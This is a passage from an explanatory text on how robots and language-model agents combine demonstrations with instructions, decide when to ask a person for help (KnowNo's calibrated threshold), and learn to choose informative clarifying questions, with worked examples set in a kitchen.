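This requires a different kind of alignment from BC-Z's. BC-Z aimed for a video encoder that reproduces the vector of the matching sentence. If the encoder did this perfectly, the video vector would contain nothing that the sentence doesn't, so supplying both would be pointless. DeL-TaCo uses a contrastive loss like T2DA's, which only requires a demonstration to be closer to its own sentence than to other sentences. The demonstration vector can therefore keep details that the words leave out, such as what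 an unfamiliar object looks like.

Yu and Mooney trained one policy on a few hundred simulated pick-and-place tasks, with 32 objects of various shapes and colours and two containers. For each new task, the robot got one demonstration and one instruction. They report that this combination worked better on new objects and instructions than either alone. They also measured the teacher's effort and found that adding an instruction substantially reduced it, because without one the teacher would have to record many varied demonstrations to rule out wrong interpretations.

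How many demonstrations an instruction can replace depends on the task. It can replace those whose only purpose is to show that colour doesn't matter, but not those that teach a difficult grip.

### When a robot should ask

A speaker doesn't know in advance which details the robot will need, and listing all of them would take longer than putting the groceries away. The robot could instead act on what it knows and ask about the rest, but it would then need a rule for when to ask.

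Allen Ren and colleagues proposed one in 2023, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their system, KnowNo, a language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability p. The robot could simply ask whenever the highest probability is low, but language models are often overconfident. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold with the help of N earlier situations for which people have marked the right step:

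1. For each earlier situation, it computes the score 1 − p for the right step. A high score means that the model considered the right step unlikely.
2. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the error rate that the user will accept. Call this score q.
3. In a new situation, it keeps every step with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

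With 99 earlier situations and an accepted error rate of 10 percent, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.75, the probability threshold is 0.25. If the model then gives the fridge door a probability of 0.55 for the milk and the top shelf 0.35, both options pass the threshold and the robot asks. If it gives the freezer 0.95 for the ice cream, the robot proceeds without asking.

If the new situation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the rule guarantees that the right step is among those the robot keeps at least 90 percent of the time. This is because the new situation's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is no higher than q at least 90 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot then has to ask more often.

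The guarantee depends on how closely the examples match the situations the robot faces. Examples from other people's kitchens are little help with an owner who keeps bread in the fridge. The guarantee also covers only the choice of a step, not the movement, so a robot that correctly chooses the top shelf may still drop the eggs.

KnowNo also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose answering a question takes the owner 5 seconds, and moving a misplaced jar takes 10. If the robot's best guess has a probability P of being right, acting on it wastes 10 · (1 − P) seconds on average, so the robot should ask only if P is below 0.5. If ice cream in the wrong place leaves a mess that takes 10 minutes to clean up, the robot should ask unless P is above 0.99.

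### Agents that don't notice the gap

Most evidence on how often agents ask questions comes from software, where experiments are easy to run. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues took real bug reports from a standard benchmark and rewrote them without important details. The programming agents could question a simulated user who had the full report.

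The agents had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, and by default they usually started work without asking. When they did ask, they used the answers well, which raised the success rate by up to 74 percent over working from the incomplete report alone. The main difficulty was therefore noticing that something was missing. One possible reason is that training and test tasks usually contain everything an agent needs, so learning to ask doesn't help on them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more readily.

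A programming agent that guesses wrong can usually undo its changes, and the user can ask for another attempt, but a household robot that puts the owner's medicine in the freezer may have ruined it.

### Choosing a good question

Asking questions is a form of exploration, and it can be much faster than trying things out. A good yes-or-no question can rule out half of the possible goals, so seven such questions are enough to find one goal among 100, because 2⁷ = 128. Trying the goals one by one takes 50.5 tries on average.

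An early example is *Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent learned to ask about its surroundings. The agent moved through a small simulated world of rooms and doors, and at every step it gave a statement such as "red door is closed" to an oracle that could see everything. The oracle answered true or false. It also gave the agent 0.2 points for a statement about a specific object in the world and deducted 0.2 for an ungrammatical one. After moving to a harder world, the agent did significantly better than one that couldn't ask.

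Such questions could fill in facts that the speaker doesn't know, like the jammed drawer, but only if somebody else can answer them. The reward is also the same whether or not the answer is useful, so it mainly teaches the agent to ask questions that have an answer.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a language model to ask informative questions. Their teacher was a small program that keeps a belief about a hidden fact θ, updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer, and picks the question a with the highest expected information gain:

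EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − E( H[p(y | θ, a)] )

H is uncertainty in bits and y is the answer. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if θ were known, for example because the user answers carelessly. With reliable answers the second term is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. If the milk is equally likely to belong in any of four places, two of them in the fridge, "Does it go in the fridge?" provides 1 bit, while "Does it go in the fridge door?" provides only 0.81 bits because the answer is probably no.

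The team had this program work through thousands of made-up problems, then trained a small language model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce its questions and write down its belief before each one. The model then faced new problems from the same three families:

| Task | Before training | After training | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden circuits with 18 questions | 0% solved | 93% solved | 100% solved |
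| Recommend a film after 10 questions about the user's taste (0 is the best rank, 1 the worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guess a secret word out of 40 | 32.0 attempts | 3.4 attempts | 2.3 attempts |

Before training, the model's film recommendations were no better than random picks. After training, it beat the strongest language models with published results on the first two tasks. On the circuits, for instance, the best of those language models got 40 percent right, counting each circuit separately, compared with 97 percent for the small model. The published results come from a 2025 benchmark, so they don't show how the newest models would do.

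Learning from well-chosen questions worked consistently better than learning from random ones. Writing down the belief made little difference for the circuits, where the answers to the questions make up most of the solution. It helped a great deal with the films, where the model must infer the user's taste from the answers and apply it to films the questions didn't cover.

However, when Li and colleagues left one family of problems out of training and tested the model on it, the skill transferred little. The model had learned which questions to ask about circuits, films or words, but not how to choose the most informative question in general.

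A robot that puts away groceries would therefore probably need training on questions about groceries. That is harder to set up than training on puzzles, because the Bayesian teacher requires a list of everything that might be true and the probability of each answer. A programmer can write such a list for 40 secret words, but somebody would have to find out how a family might want its kitchen arranged before writing one for that.
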